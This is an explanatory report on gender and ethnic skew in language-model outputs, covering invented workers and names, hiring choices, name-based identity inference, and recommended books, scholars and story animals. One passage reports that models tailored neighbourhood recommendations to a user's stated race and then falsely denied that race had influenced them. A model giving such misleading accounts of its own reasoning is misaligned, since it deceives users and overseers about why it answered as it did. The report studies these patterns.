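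OLMo 3 may also have picked up its surplus of women from other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote some of the fine-tuning answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote many of the preferred answers for the next stage. Chen and colleagues had found a large surplus of women in two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. To test this explanation, researchers could count the genders of the workers whom GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 invented in the training answers, swap those genders, and train OLMo 3 again. If the surplus disappeared, they would know that OLMo 3 had learned it from those answers. They would still not know why the other models had it, though deliberate tuning by their developers is one possibility.

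Preference optimization could favor women even with data that lean male, because it responds to the difference between the two answers in a pair. If women are 45% of the characters in the preferred answers and 40% of those in the rejected ones, training may make women more likely even though men are the majority in both. Thaler and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the older model's preference data. Male words were more common in both sets, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. The same count would be easy to do for OLMo 3's preference pairs, which are public.

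Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect, even though it emphasizes checkable tasks. About 29% of the 171,950 prompts in this stage of OLMo 3 were general chat, and another language model graded the answers to them. A grader that gave slightly higher marks to stories about women would push the model toward them. Researchers could test the grader with pairs of stories that differ only in the character's gender.

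Reward models, which are trained to score answers, probably do not favor women as a general rule. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on sentences with male and female variants. Six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear preference. A particular reward model or set of preference pairs could still favor women.

Finally, post-training may make a model's most likely choices even more likely. If it squared the odds, a job for which the base model produced 60% women would rise to 69%, while one with 20% would fall to 6%. Women's share could then rise in most jobs without anyone favoring women, as long as the base model already made them the majority in those jobs. The temperature result fits this explanation, because lowering the temperature also strengthens the most likely choice, and doing so produced more women on average.

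The evidence on whether OLMo 3's answers became more uniform is mixed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers per prompt from the same family of 7B checkpoints and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final chat version kept only 34% of the base model's diversity. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. In contrast, Gadhia and colleagues' narratives about workers became more varied in meaning after every stage. They prompted the base model differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither measure captures variety in gender, because stories that differ greatly in meaning can all be about women.

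Looking at individual jobs would test this more directly. If post-training only strengthened existing majorities, carpenters and mechanics should have become even more male, and squaring the odds should have lowered a job with 40% women to about 31%. A general push toward women would raise the share of women in all of these jobs. The published odds ratios can't distinguish the two explanations, because the regression assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every job. Estimating a separate factor for each job would distinguish them, and the existing 9,600 narratives would be enough for a first attempt.

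## Names that models invent or choose for a job

Asking a model to make up a name for a nurse shows what names it produces by default. A user can also supply several names and ask which one fits, which tests how the model treats one group's names compared with another's.

### Elias, Mara and Elara

When models invent names, they repeat a few of them very often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by sending five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Three of the eleven are first names, Elias (in 26.5% of the stories), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). Seven are occupations, led by "keeper" (48.1%), and the last is "lighthouse" (51.2%).

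Real names are far more varied than the ones models choose. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), the ten most common male names cover 16% of American men, and the ten most common female names cover a little under 8% of women.

The models chose the job along with the name, so these were not occupational prompts, and the counts include minor characters. The most common name also depended on the model. Elias came mostly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from OLMo, while Claude hardly used any of them. Across all 20,000 stories, Elias (26.5%) roughly offsets Mara and Elara (29.8% at most), so a pooled count of these names would look almost balanced by gender even though three of the models each strongly favored one.

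Hamilton and Mimno could not explain the names by how common they are in human writing. Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Even in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters and toward these harmless stories. If so few examples can make a name dominant, they might also make one gender dominant.

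### How one name changes a thousand answers

Suppose a model invents 1,000 engineers and names 250 of them Elias. The other 750 are half women and half men. Men then make up 62.5% of the engineers (250 + 375 = 625). If a new version of the model replaces Elias with Elara and changes nothing else, the share of men falls to 37.5%. An auditor would report a swing of 25 percentage points toward women, although three quarters of the answers are the same as before.

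A repeated full name affects the ethnic mix in the same way. If 250 of the 1,000 engineers were named Elena Vasquez, most readers would take at least a quarter of the model's engineers to be Hispanic women.

The effective number of names measures how much variety is left:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared share of each name)

If the other 750 answers use 75 names ten times each, the sum is 0.25² + 75 × 0.01² = 0.07, and the effective number is about 14. The thousand answers contain 76 different names but are only as varied as if they used 14 names equally often.

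Even if the model often repeats names, a thousand answers from separate conversations would put the share of men within about three points of 62.5%. But that share depends heavily on a single name, so it is a poor guide to how the model links gender with engineering in general. A simple check is to report the share with and without the most common name, here 62.5% and 50%.

### Marcus Chen the developer and Frank the plumber

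For some jobs, a model gives the same name every time. In the blog post *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of nine roles. The prompt gave the role and told the model to output only a name. The table shows five of the roles.

| Role | Answers with the surname Chen | Most common answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 100 | Marcus Chen (100) | 1 |
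| Protagonist's husband | 20 | Marcus (34) | 30 |
| Protagonist | 19 | Mara Chen (11) | 55 |
| Spaceship pilot | 0 | Kira Voss (31) | 32 |
| Plumber | 0 | Mario Castellano (17) | 46 |

These developers are all named Marcus Chen. If readers take him to be an Asian man, the group is 100% Asian and 0% women, compared with 39.8% and 20.3% in the BLS figures for 2025. The 100 plumbers have 46 different names, but all of them appear to be men, and 47 are called Frank.

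A name that a model often gives for one request can be absent when the request changes. When Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a developer, it always gave the name Marcus Chen. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked for biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts for each model version, and the name appeared in none of Sonnet 4.5's answers. It appeared in 10% when the prompts asked for a pair of characters.

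Favorite names also change between versions. In the single-expert test, Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 but 6% (two of 30) from Sonnet 4.6. Small differences between versions mean little with so few prompts, but this drop is much too large to be chance. Brzozowski and Chung attribute it to deliberate suppression, though the drop by itself doesn't show what caused it. It also doesn't show that the model's experts became more diverse, because a similar name can replace the old one. Elena Vasquez had earlier replaced Elena Rodriguez, which also suggests a Hispanic woman.

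### Choosing one candidate from a list

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, tested how GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B choose a name for a job. They selected 320 first names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), that were strongly associated with their group in US records. The prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager for one of 40 jobs and pick one name from a list of candidates with similar education and experience. In the main test, each list had eight names in shuffled order, one from each combination, and the researchers ran 400 lists per job.

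GPT-3.5 chose White women more often than any other group in 28 of the 40 jobs, and Llama 3 did so in 26. Random choice would have picked each of the eight groups 12.5% of the time and women half the time. Nghiem and colleagues could match 30 of the jobs to BLS figures for 2023, and 15 of those were mostly male. GPT-3.5 chose mostly female names in 23 of the 30 jobs, including 9 of the mostly male ones. Llama 3 did so in 22, including 8 of the mostly male ones.

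For ethnicity, they measured the distance from the workforce with the mean absolute error:

error for a job = (White gap + Black gap + Asian gap) ÷ 3

Each gap is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between a group's share of the model's choices and its share of the workforce, and the error is the average of these gaps. A model that chose 12 points too few White candidates, 12 points too many Asian candidates and the right share of Black candidates would have an error of 8. The researchers adjusted the workforce shares to cover only non-Hispanic people, because Hispanic people can be of any race in the BLS figures but each name in the test belonged to only one group. The average error was 8.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.0 for Llama 3. The difference between the models is small compared with the variation between jobs (standard deviations of 5.2 and 7.8).

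The formula leaves out Hispanic candidates. Nghiem and colleagues reported that how often a model chose Hispanic names for a job correlated with the Hispanic share of that job's workforce, with coefficients of 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for Llama 3. Even when the two percentages are correlated, they can be far apart. In a separate test with lists of four men's names, GPT-3.5 picked a Hispanic name for drywall installer only 11.5% of the time, although Hispanic people held 74.3% of those jobs.

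An error of zero would not make a model a fair recruiter, because among similarly qualified candidates the model would favor each group according to its existing share of workers in the job.

### Later hiring tests

Later studies mostly used résumés, and their results depend on what the model is asked. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed models one candidate at a time and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5's answer was yes 1.92 percentage points more often for men than for women, and 2.12 points more often for White names than for Black ones. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no clear gap. None of the 13 newer models tested for race significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names.

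GPT-3.5 favored women's names in lists but men when it judged candidates one at a time. The form of the question may be one reason for the reversal, though the studies also differ in other ways, including the information given about each candidate. Nghiem and colleagues warned that asking a model to choose among several candidates probably magnifies preferential treatment. At temperature zero, a model that rates one name slightly above the rest picks it every time, whereas a model answering yes or no about each candidate can accept them all.

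The order in which names are listed can affect a model's choice more than the names themselves. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small open models choose between two first names to complete a sentence, usually a sentence unrelated to work. The odds of choosing the name listed first were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the other, depending on the model. The models also tended to choose female names, but that effect was much smaller, so a test that always listed the man first could easily have found a tendency to choose male names.

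Models that favor women in selection may still offer them less money. When Nghiem and colleagues attached different names to the same biography, both models usually suggested lower salaries for women, with average gaps of about 1%. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, for a given résumé, models were more likely to hire the woman but recommended lower pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of matched résumés in ten combinations of model and evaluator role. The male version received the higher salary estimate in all ten, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

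Most of this evidence concerns American names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all five gave women higher scores, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3.

### Reading gender and ethnicity from a name

Nghiem and colleagues could choose names with clear associations, but an auditor of invented names has to label whatever the model produces, usually with software that looks up each name in records of real people. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) give the example of Leslie in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. If 77% of the people named Leslie in the records are women, most tools label every Leslie a woman and are wrong about the other 23%. An auditor who needs only totals can instead count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman.

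Gender is usually easier to infer from a name than ethnicity. In a survey of 19,924 social scientists, Lockhart and colleagues found that the popular tool genderize.io assigned 4.6% of people a gender different from the one they reported. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women and 100% for non-binary people, because the tool's only two labels are male and female. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners. Error rates, including names a tool could not classify, were 4.8% to 8.7% overall, 0.4% to 2.4% for Europeans and 12.8% to 18.6% for Asians. One reason for the difference is that a masculine and a feminine Chinese name can both be written "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters.

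Ethnicity is harder than gender to infer from a name. In a study by Lockhart and colleagues, four tools labelled the ethnicity of 47% to 86% of respondents correctly, even when partly correct labels were counted. The best tool was wrong about fewer than 10% of White and Asian scholars but more than half of Black scholars, many of whom have names that are also common among White Americans.

Marcus Chen's gender is easy to infer from the name, but the ethnicity a tool assigns him depends on whether it uses his first name or his surname. A surname tool would label him Asian, because most Americans named Chen are. A first-name tool would very probably choose another group. For Voss's 100 developers, switching from a surname tool to a first-name tool could change the measured Asian share from 100% to 0%.

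Lee is racially ambiguous even as a surname. In the 2010 census, 43.8% of people with the surname were Asian, 37.3% White and 16.9% Black, according to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022). When the first name is English, the inferred race can depend on how the shares for the two names are combined. Among mortgage applicants, people named Doris were 76.7% White, 13.5% Black and 3.4% Asian. One method the paper tested averages the two sets of shares, giving more weight to the more informative name, and estimates that Doris Lee is about 67% likely to be White.

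Bayes' theorem gives a different answer. Only 4.2% of the mortgage applicants were Black, so Black applicants were about 3.2 times as common among the Dorises as among all applicants. The ratio was 0.93 for White applicants and 0.54 for Asian applicants. Multiplying the shares for Lee by these ratios and rescaling them to 100% gives Doris Lee a probability of about 47% of being Black, 30% of being White and 21% of being Asian. The calculation assumes that first names and surnames are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.

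Some auditors exclude names shared across racial or ethnic groups by keeping only those above a cutoff, such as 90% of bearers in one group. Kozlowski and colleagues found that cutoffs undercount Black people and overcount White people, because a smaller share of Black people have names that meet the cutoff.

Language models can also do the labeling. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that they inferred ethnicity from US voters' names more accurately than the standard method, which combines surnames with local demographics. The labeling model should be given only the name, because including the job could introduce the stereotype the auditor is trying to measure. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) found that the same first name moved toward "female" in models' internal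 representations when the text called the person a nurse, and toward "male" when it called the person a comedian.

An invented person has no self-reported identity, so the natural thing to measure is the identity readers would infer from the name. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based inference when perceived identity is the object of study. The BLS figures, however, are based on what households report. If the software missed half of the Black nurses, even a model that copied real nurses' names exactly would seem to produce too few. Running a list of real nurses' names through the same software would show how much of a gap with the BLS figures comes from the software's labels.

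### When a tenth of the labels are wrong

Suppose software mislabels 10% of women as men and 10% of men as women. The measured share of women is then:

measured share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

| True share of women | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 87% | 80% |

If 10% of men's names are misclassified as women's and 10% of women's as men's, a model that matched the 15% base rate for women among engineers would appear to produce 22% women, seven points too many. A model that invented only men would appear to include 10% women. These errors make stereotype exaggeration look milder than it is. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it: (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 15%.

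Unequal error rates can distort the measured share of women even in a balanced group. Gender API, one of the tools that Sebo and colleagues tested, mislabeled 12.1% of the women as men but only 4.7% of the men as women when it had no information about nationality. At those rates, it would have reported about 46% women among runners who were half women.

The correction also assumes that mistakes are spread over many names. If 250 of 1,000 invented engineers are called Elias, the software gives all 250 the same label, so a mistake about that name moves the measured share by 25 percentage points. Checking the ten or twenty most common names by hand takes a few minutes and would catch the largest errors.

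## Recommended books, authors and scholars

A model can give an invented engineer any gender or ethnicity without making a factual mistake, but a person it recommends has to exist and fit the request. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the errors a model can make by presenting a mock answer that lists Albert Einstein and the television character Sheldon Cooper as early-career physicists. Adding two women to that list would not make it useful, because Einstein and Cooper would still not fit the request.

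Because the model selects from a pool of real candidates, women's share of the recommendations depends on their share of the pool and on how likely the model is to pick them:

women's share of recommendations = w × r ÷ (w × r + 1 − w)

Here w is women's share of the pool, and r is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's. If women are 40% of the pool and r is 1, they will be 40% of the recommendations. If r is 0.5, they will be 25%. A low r may mean that the model favors men, or that it favors something more common among the men in the pool, such as a large number of citations. An auditor who only counts the recommended people can't tell which, and must decide who belongs in the pool before calculating r.

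### The novels that models name

In *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 5 to 100 books. In some prompts they asked only for "books", while in others they specified fiction, classics, or the literary canon (the works critics consider most worth preserving), including a "Western" and a "global" version. The answers contained 30,302 pairs of title and author.

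The researchers looked up each author's gender, ethnicity and nationality in Wikipedia, official websites and interviews, which is more reliable than guessing from names. But they labeled an author White by default if the author looked White and claimed no other identity. Of about 1,300 different authors, 41% were women. About 78% were White, 8% Black, 8% Asian and 3% Latino, and roughly half were American. Women's share was highest, at 45%, when the prompt asked for "fiction". By model, it ranged from 33% for Llama 3.1 8B to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B.

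These percentages count every author once, no matter how often the models named them. On average, the models named men 1.6 times as often as women, so women received about 31% of the mentions (0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 1.6 × 0.58)). The share of mentions is closer to what users would see. The ten most frequently named books were more evenly split, with four written by women, and all four models named *Pride and Prejudice* more than any other book.

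The prompts partly explain the shortage of women. Four of the six descriptions specified classics or some version of the canon, which favors older books, and Toro Isaza and Kopp cite an estimate that women were only about 10% of published authors until 1900. Asking for a "global" canon instead of a "literary canon" raised the share of authors with at least one nationality from outside the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia only from 14% to 20%.

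Whether a group is overrepresented depends on the comparison. Among the American authors, 77% were White, compared with 58% of the US population and 89% of authors published in the US in 2018, according to Toro Isaza and Kopp. The 41% share of women is below half, but far above the 16% and 5% in the canons of William Bennett and Harold Bloom, two conservative defenders of the Western tradition. Toro Isaza and Kopp describe four possible references, without treating any as the obvious choice: established canons, the publishing industry, the population, and equal shares for every group.

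Few other studies have examined the gender and ethnicity of the authors that chatbots recommend to ordinary readers. Older research on the recommender systems of bookshops and reading sites provides some useful base rates.

### Five novels about nursing

Many of these older systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends books by finding patterns in what many people have read or rated. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) found that common algorithms of this kind differed in the gender mix of the authors they recommended and in how that mix related to each user's own reading.

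Ekstrand and Kluver extended the work in a preprint (2019) and then published a peer-reviewed version (2021). According to the preprint, women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress data and 37.7% of those on the reading site Goodreads. When the researchers counted each time a Goodreads user rated a book or added it to a shelf, women's share was 48.2%. All three figures exclude books whose author's gender was unknown, which were nearly half of the Library of Congress books and most of those on Goodreads.

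Suppose a user asks for five novels about nursing. The table shows how many of the five authors would be women, on average, if the model drew them at random from groups with different shares of women. Two of the shares are invented for illustration.

| Reference group | Women | Expected women among five authors |
|---|---|---|
| US registered nurses (BLS figures, 2025) | 87.3% | 4.4 |
| Authors of novels about nursing (illustrative) | 70% | 3.5 |
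| All published authors, using books on Goodreads | 37.7% | 1.9 |
| Authors of acclaimed novels (illustrative) | 30% | 1.5 |
| All published authors, using books in the Library of Congress | 22.7% | 1.1 |

The Goodreads and Library of Congress figures cover books of every kind, so they are only rough substitutes for a count of novelists. They also count books rather than authors, which gives prolific authors more weight.

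If a user asks for novels about nursing, the share of women among novelists who write about nursing is a closer base rate for the recommended authors than the share among nurses, because a novelist doesn't have to be a nurse to write a good novel about nursing. The share among nurses would be a sensible base rate for the characters. If the user asked for the best such novels, the pool would shrink, perhaps to a dozen titles whose authors nobody has counted by gender.

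With such a small pool, it is doubtful that a model should choose at random. A model that always invents a male engineer leaves out the women in the profession, but a model that always recommends the same five excellent novels may be giving each user what they asked for. The harm appears across many users, because a few authors then get nearly all of the attention.

One list of five, like one invented engineer, can't show which reference a model follows. If the names were drawn at random, exactly three would be women in 31% of lists drawn from writers of nursing novels, and in 7% of lists drawn using the Library of Congress share of women.

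### Scholars whom models recall

There is more research on recommended scholars, perhaps because publication databases make the candidates easier to count. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They compared the answers with lists of 50 important scholars per field, which they had compiled using citation counts and their own judgment.

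The models' lists did not differ significantly from the reference lists in gender, race or the share of scholars from developed countries. Men dominated both sets of lists. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars than the reference lists contained, and all three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries, but these differences could be due to chance.

With 50 names in each list, only a large difference would be statistically significant. If the reference list had five women, a model's list with none or with twelve would not differ significantly from it at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test). Combining the four fields would make the test more sensitive, but scholars who appear in several fields would count more than once.

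A list that matches the group shares can still be inaccurate. In a parallel test with papers instead of scholars, Tian and colleagues reported a precision of only 15.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for Claude.

Barolo and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about physics. They tested six open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families three times a day for a month ending in January 2025. The tasks included naming the most influential physicists, experts in a subfield, and early-career researchers. The models overrepresented men and White scholars and underrepresented Asian scholars relative to everyone in the American Physical Society's publication records. Scholars based in the United States were 30% of the society's authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

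Even apart from the different fields and models, these results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues because the reference pools differ. Suppose women are 20% of the researchers in a field but 10% of the most cited. If 10% of the scholars a model recommends are women, that share matches a reference list of eminent scholars but is half the share in the whole field. Barolo and colleagues found that the models favored highly cited and productive scholars. That is partly what a user wants when asking for the most influential physicists, but it is a mistake when the user asks for early-career researchers, and the models tended to recommend senior ones even then.

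The base rate varies within physics, as it does among the engineering specialties. Women were 32% of authors in physics education research but 14% in condensed matter and materials physics.

Models may favor eminent scholars simply because they recall them better. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) prompted three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. With loose spelling matches accepted, DeepSeek R1 recovered 70% of the expected names for highly cited researchers and 35% for less cited ones. With the strictest matching, it recovered 33% and 10%.

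A model that recalls famous people more readily can name a smaller share of women than a field contains, without directly favoring men. Suppose women are 15% of the highly cited half of a field and 30% of the other half, or 22.5% overall. If a model is twice as likely to recall someone from the highly cited half, women will be 20% of the names it recalls ((2 × 15 + 30) ÷ 3).

Kalhor and Mashhadi also describe their earlier study of coauthor lists, which compared models' answers with Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science database. It found no evidence of gender bias, but Asian and White names were overrepresented, and the lists were more accurate for Asian and White researchers. In physics, by contrast, Asian names were underrepresented. The tasks were very different, though, since a prompt about coauthors starts from a particular researcher, while a prompt about influential physicists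 allows names from the whole field.

In a second *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) examined whether users can change the mix of scholars that models recommend. They tested 22 models on physics between December 2025 and January 2026. Asking for a gender-diverse list of 100 physicists made the list more diverse. But factual accuracy fell when the prompt asked for only women or for a balanced list, and stayed high when it asked for only men. One plausible reason is that the models recall fewer female physicists and make mistakes when they run out. Web search, which the researchers tested only on Gemini models, improved the technical quality of the lists but worsened gender parity by their measure.

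### Choosing from a list of references

In all of these audits, the model generates the names, so the effects of fame, relevance and gender are mixed together. Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, separated them experimentally. The models were given the title and abstract of a real article and a list of 20, 30 or 48 works it cited, and were asked to pick the most relevant, usually ten. The listed works had real titles and abstracts but invented author names. Each work appeared with all-male names in some lists and all-female names in others, so any difference in how often a model picked it had to come from the names or from the gender mix of the list.

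The experiment covered 660 articles from 22 fields. It summarized the results with a normalized difference:

difference = (male rate − female rate) ÷ (male rate + female rate)

The selection rate for each gender is the number of times the model selected works with names of that gender, divided by the number of times it saw them. A score of zero means no preference, and a positive score means the model favored men. GPT-4o scored 0.042 when men's works came from lists where men were the minority and women's works came from lists where women were the minority. It selected works with men's names at a rate about 9% higher than works with women's names (1.042 ÷ 0.958 = 1.088). The gap was about 2% when each gender's works came from lists where that gender was the majority.

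Claude Sonnet instead favored whichever gender was more common in the list, choosing works by that gender about 4% more often. Claude Haiku also favored the majority, while GPT-4o mini showed no consistent bias in most conditions. An instruction to treat all authors neutrally, given only to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, reduced their bias only slightly.

When a list had equal numbers of works by men and women, no model showed a significant preference. This is hard to explain if GPT-4o simply favors men's names, because that preference should have appeared in balanced lists too. Perhaps the preference depends on one gender being in the minority, or was too small to detect in balanced lists.

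Tian and colleagues could have missed an effect of this size. In a pool with 10% women, a model that chose men 9% more often would recommend about 9.3% women, or an average of 4.6 women in a list of 50 scholars instead of 5. The experiment on references could detect this gap because it compared the same works under different names thousands of times. It did not test whom a model would name without a list. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, could therefore name important scholars in roughly the right proportions of women and men and still slightly favor men when it chooses between papers.

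The distinction matters for research tools that first search a database and then have a model rank the results. The search determines which results the model receives, and a preference like GPT-4o's would affect how it ranks them. Hiding authors' names from the model would remove their direct effect on the ranking but would not correct any imbalance in what the search finds.

### Recommendations that depend on who asks

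A recommendation can also change with the person asking. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, asking for American universities or for neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or a reference to something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no indication. The researchers then looked up the racial makeup of the recommended places in government statistics.

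When users stated their race, the models' recommendations shifted strongly toward places with more people of that race, except for White users, whose results hardly changed. Indirect references had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. Afterward, the researchers asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its answer. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighborhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended.

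| Request and follow-up answer | Black residents |
|---|---|
| No sign of the user's race | 12.5% |
| Signs that the user is Black; the model denied that race had an influence | 17.1% |
| Signs that the user is Black; the model acknowledged the influence | 36.5% |

The neighborhoods therefore had more Black residents than the baseline even when the model denied any influence. All seven models gave non-White users misleading denials like this.

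People disagree about whether such changes are a fault. Some object that two users who ask for the same thing should get the same answer, especially in housing, where American cities have a long history of steering minorities into particular areas. The model may also guess a user's identity wrongly, since someone who mentions basketball may not be Black. But a model that ignores identity still has default answers, and in this study they resembled the answers White users received. Other users would then have to explain more about themselves to get equally suitable answers, and some want their background taken into account. Kantharuban and colleagues want models to adapt to identity only when the user wishes it, and to be open about doing so.

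They did not test books, but the same dispute could arise there. A reader who mentions being Nigerian may welcome more Nigerian novelists, or may be tired of being recommended the same few. Reading history is a less presumptuous basis for personalization. In the preprint by Ekstrand and Kluver, several collaborative filtering algorithms recommended more books by women to people who had already rated more of them, without using the reader's gender or ethnicity. The estimated share of books by women varied widely among Goodreads users, averaging about 45% with a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points. The researchers could also adjust the recommendations to a chosen mix, such as equal numbers of men and women, with little loss of accuracy.

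When models recommend scholars, a location stated in the prompt can also affect who appears in the list and how accurate it is. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in the third *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit, varied the language, location and role in prompts to 43 models. Location had the most influence on the diversity of the recommended scholars. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less factual lists, while those that mentioned Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists of highly productive scholars.

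Personalization can also hide imbalance in the totals. If half of all readers received lists with 80% women and the other half received lists with 20%, the overall share would be 50%, although no reader had seen a balanced list. An audit that always sends the same anonymous prompt would miss this, because it only records what the model recommends when it has no information about the reader.

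## Characters for fiction and role-play

An auditor can compare an invented nurse with real nurses, but many characters people request from chatbots have no real counterparts, such as a ship's captain in a fantasy game or a talking fox who keeps a shop in a bedtime story.

### A base rate for a captain or a fox

The workforce standard applies to a realistic story about a ferry company in present-day Seattle because the captain has real counterparts. In a novel set aboard a Royal Navy ship in 1805, the counterparts are the captains of that time, who were all men, so historical accuracy is a reason to make the captain a man. A game set in an invented world has no workforce to survey. If the game's background material puts women in command of the fleet, the captain should be a woman. Otherwise the model has to choose, and an auditor could compare its choices with real captains, the captains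 in earlier fantasy novels or the people who play the game.

Real-world statistics are even harder to apply to the fox shopkeeper. About half of real foxes are female, but statistics on shopkeepers cover only humans. Ethnicity has no literal meaning for a fox, though a name or an accent can suggest one to readers.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that an invented character has no true gender or ethnicity, so no single answer can be wrong. They argue that before judging the distribution of many answers, an auditor must justify which population to compare it with. They asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the CEOs were women, compared with 33.0% of real US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents.

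For such a prompt, Zheng and colleagues use the residents of the place it names as the reference group. Counting every resident equally gives the population-share version of the balance standard. They reject the workforce as a default because its makeup partly results from unequal schooling, barriers to promotion and discrimination, and because a story can depict a job accurately without copying the mix of people who hold it. They would accept it when the purpose is to reproduce a workforce, as in a simulation or a historical reconstruction.

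Zheng and colleagues concede that others may reject their premise about residents. That premise gives no answer for an invented world, which has no real residents. They mention the intended audience as another possible reference but do not assess it. They also note that using past portrayals as the target would commit a model to repeating the history of those portrayals, which needs its own defense. That history is lopsided for animal characters. Research cited in *Neutrality Bites* found that female human characters became more common in children's books during the twentieth century, but female animal characters did not.

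### Animals in 23,800 stories

For *Neutrality Bites*, researchers gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. Each model wrote 50 continuations for every combination of animal and destination at each of two or three temperatures, which made 23,800 stories in all. Software then found the pronouns that referred to the animal. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 on 200 stories that the researchers labeled by hand.

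Averaged over the models, 40.6% of the animals were male and 2.2% were female. The other 57.2% had no gender, and the models mostly called them "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". The last column of the table leaves out the animals with no gender.

| Percent of stories | Male | Female | No gender | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5 | 3.2 | 85.3 | 22 |
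| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 71.9 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 62.0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 1.7 | 35.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 33.0 | 3 |
| People | 39.8 | 13.4 | 46.7 | 25 |

The last row comes from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 people recruited through the data journalism site *The Pudding* completed nearly the same story. The researchers concluded that people were six times as likely as the models to create a female animal. But they used the models' average across all four destinations, while the people wrote only about the river. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, which makes people 4.8 times as likely to create one.

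Cats made up more than half of the models' female animals. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. The destination and the temperature made little difference.

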